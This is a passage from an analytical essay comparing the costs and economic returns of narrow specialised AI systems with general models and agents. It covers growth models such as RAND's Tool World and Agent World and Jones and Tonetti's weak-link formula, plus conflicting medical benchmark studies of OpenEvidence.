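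Neither paper estimates the cost of using a vision-language model, which many firms would now try first. Such a model accepts a picture together with a written instruction, so a foundry can ask it to look for cracks without labelling any photographs. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) compared two of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4, with YOLO, a widely used detector that recognises only the categories in its training data. On 5,000 everyday photographs, YOLO was 91.2% accurate, Gemini 68.5% and GPT-4 71.3%. On 500 pictures of products from categories YOLO had not been trained on, it scored zero, while Gemini scored 52.3% and GPT-4 55.1%.

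Al-Hamadani budgets $11,616 for a detector with 100 categories, including $10,800 for labelling. Gemini costs 0.025 cents an image and the detector about 0.004 cents, so the detector saves about 0.021 cents an image. At that rate, it breaks even after about 55 million images, or 151,500 a day for a year. Against GPT-4, which costs one cent an image, it breaks even after about 1.2 million.

The break-even volume of 55 million images could be too low or too high. It assumes a budget for 30,000 labelled objects, whereas the standard training set for this kind of detector has 860,001, which would cost about $310,000 to label at the same rate. But the calculation also gives no value to the detector's lead of nearly 23 percentage points over Gemini. If each wrong answer costs the firm one cent, the break-even volume falls to about 4.7 million images, and at one dollar it falls to 51,000. For a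 hospital or an aircraft maker, running costs hardly matter, and the choice depends on which system makes fewer mistakes. Much better general models than the two tested are now available, so the detector's lead may have shrunk.

General models did best on consumer electronics, at 75–85%, and worst on rare specialist equipment, at 25–40%. That fits a case Svanberg and colleagues describe, in which a manufacturer wanted to identify its own broken parts from customers' photographs. They doubted that the maker of a general model would ever see enough pictures of those parts to label them correctly.

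General models have removed much of the labelling from last-mile costs, but a firm still needs engineers to connect the model to its cameras and records. Svanberg and colleagues' "bare-bones" case is close to this situation. It assumes that an existing model nearly fits the task, data and computing are free, and the firm pays a small team $165,000 to set the system up and $122,840 a year to maintain it. Even then, firms acting alone would automate only 49% of vision work, and the five-person bakery would still spend more than ten times what it saved.

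### Small models inside agents

Language models offer larger savings on running costs. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia, argues that most requests an agent sends to its language model are narrow and repetitive. An agent may ask the model to fill in the same kind of form thousands of times. Serving a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Training a small model further takes a few hours on a graphics processor (GPU), and the large model's logged answers can serve as training examples.

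Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated that small specialised models could handle 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates ordinary computer programs. These estimates are judgements from reading how the agents work, and were not tested by replacing the calls and measuring the results.

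If every call cost the same, replacing 40–70% of them with models 10 to 30 times cheaper would cut the total bill by 36% to 68%. As in Amdahl's law, the saving is limited by the share that still goes to the large model. The true saving is probably smaller, because the calls that are easiest to replace tend to be short and cheap. It could still be a lot of money for a company that runs agents all day. But the remaining calls need planning and recovery from unexpected errors, which a system made only of narrow models has the most trouble with.

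Belcak and colleagues raise two objections to their own argument, both about the cost of running models. The first is idle capacity. A supplier of one large model can pool requests from thousands of customers and keep its machines busy, while a narrow model may sit idle most of the day. Suppose a rented processor costs $2 an hour and can answer 100,000 requests in that time. At full use, each request costs 0.002 cents. If only 500 requests arrive, each costs 0.4 cents, two hundred times as much. The second objection is the expense of the skilled staff needed to set up the machines and keep them running. Belcak and colleagues reply that scheduling software is improving and set-up costs are falling, but accept that on this question "the jury is still out".

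Measurements from a chip start-up show that sharing a processor among users can greatly reduce the energy needed for each token, a word or piece of a word. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, ran a model with 1.7 billion parameters on an Nvidia B300, a leading data-centre processor. It used 994 millijoules per token with one user and 347 with sixteen, though each of the sixteen waited three times as long for the next token.

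Small models can also be general, so a firm can get much of the saving credited to specialisation by using a smaller model or owning the machine. According to *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025), Magistral Small, a small general model, becomes cheaper than commercial services within 0.4 to 3 months if it is heavily used and runs on a single $2,000 graphics card. It performed about as well as Claude 4 Sonnet but about 16% worse than Grok 4.

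Cheng, Liu and colleagues make a similar case for mixing models in *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (2026). They worked out the cheapest way for an imaginary traffic control centre to do five jobs, from watching road cameras to writing incident reports. Using commercial closed models for everything costs at least $1,110 a month. Using smaller open models for four jobs and a closed one for the incident reports costs $34 a month. All the models in this mixture are general-purpose. The one narrow vision model they considered would have cost less than a dollar a month, but they ruled it out because they assumed it misses 11% of dangerous events, just over their limit of 10%.

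This 97% saving depends heavily on one model's price. Nearly all of the $1,110 goes to processing 144,000 camera pictures a month with GPT-4o, the only closed model available for that job. At the price Al-Hamadani gives for Gemini, the same pictures would cost $36. If Gemini were accurate enough, the all-closed option would cost about $44 a month, and the mixture would save $10. The quality scores are also invented, as Cheng and colleagues make clear, so the exercise is useful mainly as a method.

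The largest saving reported here is for a derived specialist. In *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models*, Platt and Nayak (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about ship movements, such as which vessels near Los Angeles had changed course sharply in the past hour. They trained it for 12 hours on one processor, using 21,543 questions and answers that two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote based on US ship-tracking records. They estimate that at about 10,000 questions a day, GPT-4o would cost $2.19 million a year and their own model $8,400, a 261-fold difference.

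The saving looks real, but the ratio is probably too high, because it implies that GPT-4o costs 60 cents a question. The average question came with about 74,000 tokens of ship data, which would cost about 18 cents to read at the price Cheng and colleagues list for GPT-4o. At that price, the saving would be about 80-fold. The $8,400 also leaves out the work of building the system, including two earlier attempts with other models, one of which invented ship positions.

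Accuracy is the bigger problem. The small model got 75 of 100 hand-checked answers right, counting a number as correct if it was within 10% of the true value, and 70.8% of 500 answers in an automatic check. Platt and Nayak report no score for GPT-4o on the same questions, so their results don't show how much accuracy a user gives up for the saving. If GPT-4o would have scored 85%, the small model would make 365,000 extra mistakes a year, which would wipe out even the full saving of $2.18 million if each mistake cost more than about $6. Mistakes on a dashboard that someone glances at may well cost less than that, but they would cost far more if a coastguard sent out a boat each time.

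Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) want to extend the approach to all of AI. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, they propose "societies" of small models, each expert in one domain, with only the relevant ones running for any request. They expect this to cut the energy used per request by orders of magnitude. They base their argument on the design and give no measured cost comparison, and the model that would assign the work is itself a small general-purpose one. Large models can also save computation by running only some of their parts for each token, as in the "expert" networks Drexler cited, but the whole model must stay in memory. Kimi K2, an open model of this type, needs 16 data-centre processors costing $240,000 in all, according to *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*.

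### Falling prices

Most of these comparisons use prices from a single point in time, but the price of general models has been falling quickly. As it falls, each use of a specialist saves less, and the break-even volume rises. The volume rises faster than the price falls because it depends on the gap between the two running costs. If the general model in the invoice example drops from 5 cents to 1 cent, the specialist needs 40 million invoices to pay for itself instead of 4.4 million, and if the price drops to 0.5 cents, the specialist never pays for itself.

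Al-Hamadani reports that the price of Gemini Flash fell 80%, from 0.125 to 0.025 cents an image. This raised his detector's break-even point from 9.6 million images to 55 million. He notes that the price of labelling by hand has hardly changed in a decade.

Whether a specialist pays for itself also depends on how the general model's price changes, which the firm has to guess. Suppose the firm handles a million invoices a year and the general model's price halves every year. The specialist saves $45,000 in the first year, $20,000 in the second, $7,500 in the third and $1,250 in the fourth. After that it costs more to run than the general model, and the firm has recovered less than $74,000 of its $200,000. With steady prices, it would have recovered the full amount within four and a half years. A firm that expects prices to fall therefore has a good reason not to build a specialist, even when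 today's prices seem to justify one.

The specialist's costs can also fall. If the cost of building it and the running costs of both the specialist and the general model all halve, the break-even volume stays the same. General models are already making specialists cheaper to build. In the ship-tracking project, hiring experts to write the 21,543 questions and answers would have cost far more than using a general model. This saving is large for specialists derived from general models, but an economy without general-purpose models would have to pay people to do the labelling again.

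Running costs may fall further for small models than for large ones. Manohararajah and Thangarasa have designed a chip around the structure of one small model, which they redesigned along with it. They estimate that the chip would use 1/690 as much energy per token as a B300 GPU serving the same twelve users. They haven't manufactured it, and energy is only part of the cost of a token. The chip could run models with different skills, but only if they share that structure. It is meant to handle small jobs alongside a large general model, so it would reduce the cost of mixtures of general and narrow models at least as much as the cost of strictly narrow systems.

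A lower price per token does not always mean a lower price per job. As Belova and colleagues point out, models that reason at length before answering can use orders of magnitude more computation on each request. If a firm keeps moving to the newest general model, its cost per invoice may barely change, which would leave more room for a narrow model. But the firm can also keep using last year's general model for routine invoices at last year's price or less, and a narrow model has to beat that price.

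## Growth models of economies with AI tools and with AI agents

A firm that switches to a cheaper model saves a similar amount each year, but economic growth compounds. After 20 years, an economy growing at 2% a year is 1.5 times its original size, and one growing at 5% is 2.7 times. If broad, independent AI makes an economy grow even slightly faster than specialised tools do, the output lost by using specialised tools will eventually outweigh any saving on running costs.

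### RAND's two worlds

The most direct estimate of this difference comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) modelled two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can do people's jobs at least as well as people can, and firms can create more agents by buying more computers.

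Output in Tool World follows a standard formula:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α).

Y is gross domestic product (GDP), K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, L is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology, which makes each worker more productive. The exponent α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, measures how strongly output responds to capital. In Agent World, L becomes L + ωN, where N is the number of agents and ω, which ranges from 1 to 10, is the number of human workers each agent can replace. If there were as many agents as human workers, and each agent were as productive as a worker, output would immediately rise by 57%, then rise further as firms reinvested part of the gain.

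The number of agents depends on the stock of AI hardware. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on hardware each year, and hardware prices fall by 15% a year. A conversion factor gives the number of agents that each unit of hardware can run. Starting in a year between 2026 and 2030, this factor also rises as computing gets cheaper, to represent agents helping to create more agents.

AI also affects research, which improves technology:

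yearly change in A = λ × R × A^φ.

R is the total research effort, and Sytsma chooses λ so that productivity initially grows by 0.9% a year. Because φ is about 0.45, ideas get harder to find, and each time A doubles, its growth rate falls by about a third unless R increases. In Tool World, R is the number of human researchers, adjusted for AI making each of them 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, R is the number of human researchers plus the AI researchers, each counted as 1 to 20 people.

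Nobody knows the right values for agents that do not yet exist, and Sytsma calls several of his ranges "pure speculation". He therefore simulated both worlds 1,000 times, each time with a random combination of values.

Growth averages 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. The mean gap between the two worlds is 3.8 percentage points a year, and the median is 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's GDP is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's. Sytsma elsewhere rounds this to "nearly four times" or to three times.

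A few extreme runs, in which Agent World becomes several orders of magnitude richer, raise this average. An economy growing at Agent World's median rate of 4.6% would be about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's in 2045, which is still a very large advantage but much smaller than the average.

The gap depends most on the conversion factor from hardware to agents, but spending on hardware and the agents' productivity in research also have large effects. Growth rises sharply only after agents take over nearly all research. It barely rises when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but when they make up more than 90%, Agent World's lead reaches at least 25 percentage points a year by 2045.

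Tool World comes out ahead in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. Sytsma explains that agents in these runs are inefficient and short of computing power. The equations suggest that Tool World also leads because its human researchers get a boost from AI tools, which the equation for Agent World leaves out. Agents can only add to the workforce, so Tool World can lead only through research, and it does so when agents are scarce enough that the boost adds more to research than they do.

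### The price of forgoing agents

Aguirre and Tegmark accept some loss of income for safety but do not say how much. Sytsma's model gives a rough figure for the next two decades. He calculates the present value of 20 years of output in each world, discounted at 8% a year, and then asks how much more Tool World would have to produce for a planner to find the two equally attractive.

Tool World's output would have to be 10% to 23% higher to make up for the lack of agents, depending on how strongly the planner dislikes risk. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives little weight to the rare runs with very fast growth. At this discount rate, 20 years of Tool World output are worth about 12 times the GDP of 2025, so the shortfall over the whole 20 years is between 1.2 and 2.8 times that year's GDP. Safety and the other benefits of forgoing agents would have to be worth at least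 that much.

Sytsma considers the threshold "relatively modest" when the danger might include human extinction. He assumes that agents are safe and reliable, so he subtracts nothing from Agent World for the chance of a disaster. But stopping the calculation in 2045 favours Tool World, because the threshold would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the difference in growth continued.

### What the gap measures

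Tool World grows slowly largely because Sytsma defines its workforce as growing no faster than the human population, whereas Agent World can add workers as fast as it can build computers. He calls the resulting difference "unsurprising". He treats Agent World as an upper bound because he also assumes that agents and people are perfect substitutes and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or unrest.

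The model probably undervalues tools as well. AI tools in Tool World help researchers but have no direct effect on anyone else's work. In the model, an invoice reader that lets one clerk do the work of two would add nothing to output unless it also helped researchers. This helps explain why 20 years of AI tools make Tool World only 3% richer than an economy without AI. If tools made every worker 50% more productive by 2045, the production formula would give a gain of 30% even before any extra investment.

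A bigger problem for comparing narrow and general systems is that the equations do not include the breadth of an AI system's abilities. Sytsma describes Tool World as containing narrow, specialised systems and Agent World as the arrival of AGI, but he varies whether AI can work without people and replace them. So a general-purpose model that only gives advice belongs in Tool World.

A combination of narrow AI systems that act without human supervision fits neither Tool World nor Agent World. For example, a system that reads, checks and pays routine invoices does a clerk's work, which Tool World rules out. Agent World does not describe it either, because agents there add to the total supply of labour as if they could do any job, and the invoice system cannot nurse a patient or design a bridge. Once the system had processed every invoice, more copies of it would be worth very little.

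If Drexler is right that AI services could cover all human work, including the building of new services, Sytsma's equations for Agent World would also describe those services. The economy could then gain the extra 3.8 points of growth without any general agents. If services can cover only part of the work, the model can't be used to calculate what they would add. The gap between the two worlds is therefore an estimate of what AI labour is worth when it can replace people in all work. It does not show what kind of system could do that.

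### Weak links

A model that divides work into separate tasks is better suited to this question. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has developed one around "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts the standard example. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because rubber seals became brittle in the cold, and the quality of its other parts could not make up for that.

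Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the output of all tasks with this formula:

Y = (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Here Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is its importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. When σ is 0.5, the formula for speeding up some tasks is the same as Amdahl's law.

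Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and a total output of 100, and σ is 0.3. Machines then make nine of the tasks ten times as productive. Total output rises to only 264, far short of 1,000, because the tenth task has not improved. Making the nine tasks infinitely productive would raise output only to 268. Doubling the productivity of the tenth task instead would raise it from 264 to 494.

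This weakens one common argument for narrow AI. Aguirre stresses that narrow systems can outperform people at almost any well-defined task, but in this example the first tenfold improvement at nine tasks yields almost all the benefit of excelling at them. After that, the economy gains much more from a mediocre system for the tenth task than from better systems for the other nine.

The example keeps the same people on the tenth task. If all the workers replaced by machines moved to that task and did it as well as the people already there, its output would also rise tenfold and total output would reach 1,000. Narrow systems can therefore help with tasks they cannot do, by freeing people to do them. How much they help depends on whether workers can move between occupations, for example from invoice clerk to nurse.

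Jones and Tonetti use the same approach to estimate what would happen if AI made part of the economy's work free. If a share s of GDP goes to tasks that become infinitely productive, and nobody changes jobs, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would add less than 1% to GDP when σ is 0.3 and about 2% when σ is 0.5. If cognitive labour, meaning any work a person could do remotely with a computer, receives about a third of GDP, an unlimited free supply of it would add only 18%.

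These figures depend heavily on σ, which is hard to measure. Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from the published version of Jones's essay on the economics of AI, in which replacing half of all inputs adds 19% to GDP. That gain corresponds to a σ of 0.2. With a σ of 0.3 the gain would be 35%, and with a σ of 0.5 output would double.

The history of automation shows why automating more tasks matters. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. The estimate is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's judgments of which tasks businesses had automated and when. With a σ of 0.1, the estimated loss is smaller but still 57%.

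This history partly supports each side. It suggests that an economy loses a great deal if its machines stop spreading to new tasks, which is a reason to value breadth. But the machines that produced most of this growth were narrow, such as combine harvesters for threshing and robots for spot-welding. Specialised technology spread across the economy because people kept inventing new machines.

Weak links also slow the effects of AI in Jones and Tonetti's forecasts. If automation continues at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Growth could then become explosive before 2060, but only if no essential task still needs people. If machines can never do some small share of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better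 at those tasks.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He uses radiology to show that a job can survive the automation of its best-known task. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones points out that radiologists are now more numerous and better paid, because they do much besides read scans.

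How long people remain the weak links depends partly on how general AI becomes. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest case it attributes to Jones and Tonetti, and traces most of the disagreement to this question. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from a century of machines that each took over particular tasks. Bayesian Investor expects learning to transfer between tasks and general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker by about 2030, after which shortages of things like energy, rather than human labour, would limit growth. The prediction about robots is bold, and Bayesian Investor offers little evidence that progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. But it is right that the record of narrow machines is a weak guide to machines that can learn new jobs.

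### Large gains and uneven abilities

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu is much more sceptical about AI's near-term effects but also links very large gains to generality. He expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.55% in total over a decade, with firms profitably automating only about 5% of tasks. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that for huge productivity gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI".

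His reason is that most studies of AI and productivity look at easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy. Much valuable work depends on context, judgement and connections between fields. This is a serious objection to relying on a fixed list of tasks, but it is based on the weaknesses of current models and does not test what combinations of narrow systems can do. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who kept his approach but changed some of his empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times his estimate.

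Acemoglu's statement is also only about automation. He thinks AI could do more good by helping people perform tasks that were previously impossible. His example is a tool that reliably distils the best research in a field and lets its user question it. Such a tool could be fairly specialised. This gives advocates of tools a reason to expect worthwhile gains, though not the explosive growth of some Agent World runs.

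The model in *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) helps separate total output from wages. Ide and Talamàs assume that each problem requires two kinds of knowledge, that AI is better than people at one kind and worse at the other, and that people and machines can consult each other.

Suppose the two kinds of knowledge are technical knowledge and an understanding of customers, and that problems vary evenly and independently in how much of each they require. A machine has enough technical knowledge for 90% of problems but enough understanding of customers for only 20%. A person has enough technical knowledge for 50% and enough understanding of customers for 60%. Alone, the machine solves 18% of problems and the person 30%. If they can combine partial solutions, the machine handles the technical side, the person handles the customer side, and together they solve 54%. If they can only exchange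 complete solutions, they solve 38%.

Now suppose developers improve the machine's understanding of customers from 20% to 50%. Alone, it solves 45% of problems instead of 18%, but the pair that combines partial solutions still solves 54%, so the person adds much less. If there are ten machines per person and each consultation takes half as long as a problem, total output per person in the model rises from 2.7 solved problems to 4.9, and the wage falls from 0.88 to 0.38.

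In this model, better AI always raises total output, even when it lowers wages. Uneven AI can be best for wages if people and machines can combine partial solutions. If they can share only complete solutions, AI that is good at everything can be best for wages too. So whether limiting AI would protect wages, as Aguirre expects, depends on how well people and machines can combine partial solutions.

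All the machines in their model have the same knowledge, so two machines with opposite strengths never work together. Suppose the model also included such a pair, with one machine scoring 90% and 20%, and the other 20% and 90%. If they can combine partial solutions, they solve 81% of problems, the same as one general machine that scores 90% on both. If they can exchange only complete solutions, they solve 32%. These percentages don't account for the cost of consultation.

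### A model of the missing case

A growth model of autonomous narrow compositions could start from Jones and Tonetti's tasks and add the cost of building and integrating a narrow system for each one. Firms would automate common tasks and leave rare ones to people, as in the break-even calculations for invoices. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks, but this model would also need new tasks to appear over time, with a delay before anyone built systems for them. It would have to include how well the narrow systems combine partial solutions and what share of research they can do. In Sytsma's simulations, growth takes off only when agents do nearly all research, so a composition that could do half of it might add little. To isolate the effect of breadth, the model would have to give general agents the same freedom to act, computing budget and safety assumptions as the narrow compositions.

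Researchers have not measured most of these quantities, but Jones and Tonetti's formula for free tasks can illustrate their effects. Suppose narrow compositions can do three-quarters of the work that general agents can do, and σ is 0.3. If general agents can do only the cognitive third of the economy's work, an economy with general agents is about 5% larger than one with compositions, because physical work limits output in both. If general agents can do 95% of all work, and compositions can still do three-quarters as much, the economy with general agents is more than twice as large.

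Both figures assume that nobody changes jobs. If people moved into the work that machines could not do, both economies would be richer, but the gap between them would widen, because general agents would free more people to share fewer remaining tasks. Combinations of narrow systems can therefore come close to the economic returns of general agents while both leave much essential work to people, but they fall behind once general agents can do nearly all of it.

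## Head-to-head tests of specialised and general systems on the same tasks

How closely combinations of narrow systems can match general agents depends first on how well specialised systems do individual tasks. Researchers can test this by giving a specialised and a general system the same questions. The most thorough tests of this kind are in medicine, where two research teams reported opposite results about the same product in June 2026.

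### Two studies of OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions with references to the medical literature. It is free to verified American clinicians and carries advertising. The company estimates that 40% of physicians use it (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). UpToDate Expert AI does a similar job for subscribers to UpToDate, a medical reference work.

General models outperformed both products in the first study, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Vishwanath and a team at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. The team used 500 exam-style questions from MedQA, a public collection; 500 health questions from HealthBench, a public test built by OpenAI; and 100 questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private version of GPT during their work. Three general models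 graded the HealthBench answers by majority vote. Twelve physicians graded the answers to the clinicians' questions from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three of them graded each answer without knowing which system wrote it.

The table gives the team's physician scores alongside the exam and HealthBench scores from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, was a baseline for the real questions.

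| System | Exam questions (% right) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

At the lower end of the exam results, Claude led OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. The results on real questions are better evidence. All 12 physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools, and the tools did no better than a free search summary. UpToDate also declined to answer 19% of the questions.

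The physicians did not flag any one system significantly more often for harmful content or invented facts. OpenEvidence scored worst on clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath's team concluded that its weakness was in communication rather than knowledge. That seems a little generous, because 12 of the graders' 33 notes about missing safety-critical information concerned OpenEvidence, compared with two to four for each general model. But leaving a note was optional, and the team devised the categories afterwards.

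Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026 and compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search. They recruited 149 physicians to judge the answers in pairs, each within their own specialty. The physicians did not know which systems they were comparing and could rate the answers about equal.

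The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness (+30), completeness (+31), ease of checking (+26) and quality of sources (+39).

A win difference of 25 points still leaves many comparisons that OpenEvidence tied or lost. Even against GPT-5.5, its weakest competitor, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and not really different in 40%. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that a physician called "much better", OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy fell to about 10 points.

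### Why the results differ

Progress in general models cannot explain the reversal, because it would have helped them in the later study. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first in a preview version. OpenEvidence, however, may have improved between February, when Vishwanath's team put the real questions to it, and June. For the exam and HealthBench questions, the team compared answers collected from the clinical tools in autumn 2025 with answers from general models of February 2026. This was unfair to the clinical tools, but it probably did not decide the result. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a first version of the paper, had already found older general models ahead on the same two tests.

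The source of the questions is a more promising explanation. Each team took its real questions from users of the kind of system that won in its study, and clinicians may bring different problems to each kind. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre and took no part in either study, told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. Many of the questions in Feng's sample are about simple facts, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a mass.

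But the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench. When Feng's physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 14 points. Vishwanath's team, using a different scale, had found OpenEvidence at least 14 points behind every general model on HealthBench.

On HealthBench, Vishwanath's team had three AI judges check each answer against a list of criteria fixed in advance, while Feng's team used physicians, who could reward whatever they found useful. HealthBench also includes conversations with patients, and one of the journal's reviewers objected that a tool written for physicians should not lose marks for communicating poorly with the public. That objection does not apply to the 100 real questions, because physicians judged how clear those answers were to clinicians.

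Reviewers also worried that AI judges would favour systems like themselves. To check this, Feng and colleagues had three general models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the models' full rankings often differed from the physicians', but the models generally agreed with the physicians on the winner. A general model therefore does not necessarily mark a specialist down.

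Presentation may have mattered a good deal. Vishwanath's team copied OpenEvidence's answers from its website, whereas Feng's team obtained them through a direct software connection and displayed every system's answers in the same format. Vishwanath's team scored clarity, OpenEvidence's weakest point, while Feng's scored the quality of sources and the ease of checking, both of which OpenEvidence is designed to provide. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy is harder to explain this way.

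Longer answers tended to win in Feng's study, which may explain much of GPT-5.5's last-place finish. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and its win difference for accuracy was −23 when its answer was shorter and +2 when it was longer. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead, because its answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, and it was still 17 points ahead on accuracy when its answer was the shorter one.

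The general models may also have seen MedQA and HealthBench during training. This could have inflated their scores on both benchmarks in Vishwanath's study, but not on the 100 private questions, where they also scored higher. In Feng's study they scored lower on HealthBench despite the same possible advantage.

The graders are a weakness of both studies. One study used only twelve physicians. Feng's used 149, the 1.2% who completed the survey among the 12,000 OpenEvidence had emailed, and about half of them had accounts with the company. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 34 points among account holders and by 23 among the others, so familiarity may have widened its lead but was not necessary for it. In both studies, two physicians who graded the same answers often disagreed slightly.

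Commercial interests also complicate the comparison. OpenEvidence supplied the questions for Feng's study, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with the company, and they fixed their analysis in advance and did it without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence accuses the NYU team of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It claims that the researchers asked to use its software to power a competing in-house system, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. It has called for a retraction and a public apology. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that they stand by their results and disclosed their interests as the rules require. Even if true, the accusation would not explain why 12 physicians preferred the general models without knowing which system was which, but a team with a stake in the result could have chosen questions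 or systems that favoured that result.

Most plausibly, each kind of system does somewhat better on the questions its own users ask, and OpenEvidence either improved or benefited from the cleaner presentation in June. Someone could test this by giving both sets of questions to the same physicians, with current versions of every system. Feng's team has published its questions and answers, but Vishwanath's team has released only samples.

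### Specialists built on language models

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are both built on language models, as one of the journal's reviewers pointed out, and they take questions from every branch of medicine. Their makers have not published details of how they work, but products of this kind typically give a language model further medical training or have it look up trusted documents before answering. The two studies therefore measure what such customisation adds to a language model, not how well a strictly narrow system would do. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering for a particular group of users, and accept that better instructions might have improved the general models' performance.

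Customisation can also make a small model competitive. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, a medical version of Google's small general model Gemma 3. MedGemma outperformed much larger general models on medical images. The most expensive model in the comparison cost 500 times as much to run as the smallest version of MedGemma. MedGemma also did almost as well as Gemma 3 on general tests, so it lost little breadth by specialising.

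Specialised systems have a weaker record on text. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones, although a larger MedGemma model often came second. The models differed in age and size, so this is poor evidence that medical training does not work.

*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* tests a model with 0.1 billion parameters on a job with fixed rules, sorting patients' online requests into a hospital's own administrative categories. It beat a general model and a medical model about 70 times its size. The comparison was uneven, because the small model had trained on the hospital's records and the larger ones had not. But many firms face the same choice between training a small model on their own records and using a large one without further training.

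### Retinal scans and Chinese law

*When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) examines how specialised the initial training of narrow image models needs to be. It compares models first trained on retinal images with models first trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Both groups then received further training on four tasks in diagnosing eye disease.

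RETFound, the specialised starting model, has 303 million parameters, while the best ImageNet models have about 28 million. RETFound was more accurate on only one of the four tasks, grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy (a disease of the blood vessels in the eye), where it scored 71.2% against 69.6%. A small ImageNet model led on the other three by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. On a score that gives rare grades the same weight as common ones, the two were level on retinopathy and RETFound moved ahead on glaucoma.

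Models that learned each task from scratch were on average 5 to 18 percentage points less accurate than those first trained on other images. Every model in the study ended up narrow, able only to sort scans into a few categories, so the results do not show how a general chatbot would compare. They suggest that developers can often build a good narrow model cheaply from broad but simple image training. ImageNet models need retraining for each new job, so an economy without general-purpose models could still use them.

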